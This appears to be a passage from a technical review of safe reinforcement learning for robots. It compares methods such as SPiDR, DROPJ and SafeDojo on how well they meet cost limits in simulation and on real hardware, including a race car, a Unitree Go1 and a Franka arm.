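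As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, and it met the cost limit on all of them, while plain domain randomisation and training in a single simulator both failed on all six. Four tasks came from the Real-World RL suite, one was the harder Point goal task from Safety Gym, and one was a race car. In each task, the test environment differed from all the training simulators in some way that randomisation did not cover. For example, the two-legged walker had a torso of fixed length in training and of varying length in the test.

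So the penalty protected against errors that all the simulators shared, probably because different errors matter in the same situations. On the cart-and-pole task, disagreement was highest for strong pushes and near the upright position, where the pole is unstable. Errors in motor strength and pole length both do the most harm there. The penalty would probably not protect against a doorstep missing from the simulators, because a doorstep has little to do with motor strength.

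RAMU, a robust method that trains in one simulator and builds caution about model error into its value estimates, did about as well as SPiDR on the Real-World RL suite tasks. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method within the limit.

### Two physical robots

As and colleagues then transferred policies to a remote-controlled race car, which had much the same task as in SOOPER's tests, and to a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The Go1 had to follow speed commands. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the robot's legs could collide with each other. The researchers ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

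Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR met the limit on both. On the car, SPiDR also earned a higher return, because the other policies often drove past the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of return in the transfer from simulation. The Go1 result was the same when the researchers replaced SAC with PPO.

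The comparison with RAMU on the Go1 is less informative because RAMU used its default settings and a single simulator. RAMU completed only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell, but As and colleagues expect that RAMU would transfer better with domain randomisation.

They also tested a much simpler safety margin on the car by lowering the cost limit in simulation. Limits of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the original limit. With a limit of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. Lowering the limit also requires the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR requires it mainly where the simulators' predictions differ.

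### When engineers know what they left out

Some simulators are wrong on purpose. To make training faster, engineers may let the policy set a drone's tilt directly, although a real drone needs time to reach the tilt that it is told to adopt. All randomised versions of such a simulator share the error, but its cause is known. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, use this to bound the probability that the real system stays safe for a whole run:

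$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

In the simplified simulator, the policy fails with probability at most $\delta$. The tilt error starts at $e_0$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the error remains after each step, and each change in commanded tilt adds $\beta$ times the size of the change. $D$ is the total change in commanded tilt over the run, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement.

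With invented values of $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 0.1$ per degree, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and no initial error, a run with 2 degrees of total change has at least a 79% probability of being safe. With 10 degrees, the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Better tracking and smoother commands improve the bound, but it is too loose for long flights or those with a lot of maneuvering.

### "Zero unsafe states" in a driving game

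The strongest claims about safe training concern agents that practise in a model fitted to recordings. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) reported zero unsafe states during training for such agents. The environment was Car Racing, a computer game in which the agent sees the track from above, so the study's "real world" is the original game. The baseline, a model-free agent that learned in the game itself, spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass.

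Their method, DROPJ, has four stages:

1. People play the original game, and a world model learns from the recordings.
2. A person plays inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes there.
3. The person compares pairs of short clips from these simulated drives. If exactly one clip is unsafe, the safe one wins outright. If both are safe, the person states a preference, which counts for less. A reward model learns from about 500 such answers.
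4. In the original game, the agent simulates many random action sequences in the world model, executes the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

The agent takes no step in the original game before stage 4, so $V_{\text{training}}$ is zero no matter how badly the agent drives later. The real risk falls in stage 1, when Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They mostly drove safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose to give the model examples of failure. If just over 8% of those 600,000 steps were on grass, the recordings contain as many unsafe steps as the baseline's training.

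Those steps harmed nobody in the game, but with a physical car, the human driver and anyone nearby would bear the risk before training starts. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest controlled failures, such as rolling a vehicle gently into foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain. People can choose where and how these accidents happen, which is an advantage over an agent that learns by trial and error.

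Another experiment strengthens the case for the learned model. With just 25 recorded episodes, DROPJ's return and time on grass got only slightly worse. Those recordings contain 25,000 steps, so even if the car had been on grass throughout, its total steps on grass would be half the baseline's. With 10 episodes, the agent could barely drive.

The baseline was also easy to beat on safety, because it earned 10 points for each new piece of track and lost 1 for leaving the road, with no cost limit. A constrained learner such as PPO-Lagrangian would probably have spent less time on grass.

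The agents' behavior at deployment depended on the questions asked in stage 3. Agents that learned from plain preferences, with no questions about safety, still cut corners and sometimes spun off the road. DROPJ slowed down in turns and spent significantly less time on grass. An agent that learned from a second person's answers did not touch the grass in 10 episodes and earned a return of 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for the baseline. With only 10 episodes tested, violations could still occur in up to a quarter of all episodes, at the 95% confidence level.

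Deployed agents avoided accidents less reliably in a harder version with potholes and other cars. Giving more weight to one kind of accident tended to reduce it but increase another. For example, an agent that took great care to avoid cars and potholes drove onto the grass more often. An agent that took less care with cars also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. The reward model's safety advantage depended on the person's accuracy and no longer held once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

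### SafeDojo: collisions in simulation, then a real arm

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot arm. The arm has to complete a task, such as moving an object, without touching nearby obstacles.

Here the learned model generates video, predicting the next eight frames from the current image and the planned commands. A classifier uses these frames to estimate whether the task has succeeded, and another network estimates the probability of contact at each step. For each starting image, the agent simulates 16 attempts and compares them. It becomes more likely to repeat those with above-average success and less likely to repeat those with above-average contact. A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance between the two goals.

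The simulated tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 robot-arm tasks in a physics engine. Obstacles stand close to the target object in Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path in Level II. None of the methods was trained on Level II. The figures below are percentages of attempts, except in the "with contact" columns, which give the percentage of completed tasks in which the arm touched an obstacle.

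| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed safely | Level I: with contact | Level II: completed | Level II: completed safely | Level II: with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1 | 39.0 | 25 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 17 |
| AEGIS (safety filter) | 32.4 | 28.5 | 12 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 8 |
| PPO (model-free, no constraint) | 54.1 | 39.9 | 26 | 52.1 | 43.3 | 17 |
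| SafeVLA (model-free, constrained) | 54.3 | 45.0 | 17 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 12 |
| WMPO (learned model, no constraint) | 60.6 | 44.9 | 26 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 17 |
| SafeDojo (learned model, constrained) | 64.5 | 53.3 | 17 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 13 |

SafeDojo safely completed the most tasks on Level I, 8.25 percentage points more than SafeVLA. About one in six completed tasks involved contact with an obstacle under both methods, so SafeDojo's lead came from completing more tasks overall. The two were practically tied on Level II. The constraint seems to have affected contact more than the learned model did, since WMPO, which has a learned model but no constraint, touched obstacles as often as plain PPO.

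In these tests, the physics engine is the environment where violations count, and training SafeDojo's model required collisions in it. The training data for each of the four groups of tasks contained 750 attempts with a collision and 750 without, for a total of 3,000 attempts with collisions. *SafeDojo* describes the training as free of risky real-world exploration, which is true of the later policy updates. But the benchmark stands in for reality, so the collisions in the training data should be counted in $V_{\text{data}}$.

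For the physical tests, each task added 50 collision-free demonstrations on a real Franka arm, while every example of unsafe behaviour came from the physics engine. Averaged over five tasks, the real arm completed 76% of its attempts and avoided contact in 70%, the best averages of all the methods. It therefore finished the task but touched an obstacle in at least 6% of attempts. *SafeDojo* urges caution about these results because the number of trials was modest.

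The contact predictor is better documented than most. In tests on simulated data, when given one step with contact and one without, it predicted a higher risk for the step with contact 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. At the end of training, the average predicted risk was 0.10, below the limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* notes that this does not establish that the policy meets its constraint in deployment.

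### Tuning on the real machine

Few simulator-trained policies are finalized without any real data. To set SPiDR's penalty weight $\lambda$, for example, As and colleagues recommend choosing a range in simulation, starting on the real robot with the largest value, and lowering it until the real cost closely matches the limit. They tested weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the race car, and 45 gave a good return within the limit.

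They argue that this procedure is still safe on first contact, because a large enough initial weight makes the first run safe and later runs are only for improving the return. However, the engineer must know in advance how large the weight needs to be, and each reduction brings the robot closer to a violation. With a weight of zero, which is plain domain randomisation, both robots broke the limit.

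It is also hard to know when to stop, because the average cost of five trials is a noisy estimate.

Other methods use real trials to choose among finished policies. According to As and colleagues, SafeAPT (2022) trains a varied set of policies in simulation, then uses safe Bayesian optimisation, a cautious form of search, to find one that is safe and effective on the real robot. If the environment changed slightly, Kazantzidis and colleagues would record a few more real drives and update both of their models, which again puts the risk on whoever drives.

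All of these adjustments are small compared with continued learning, in which every update can produce a policy that was never tested in the simulator. In 2025, As and colleagues called combining simulator-trained policies with safe online exploration an important next step, and SOOPER followed in 2026.
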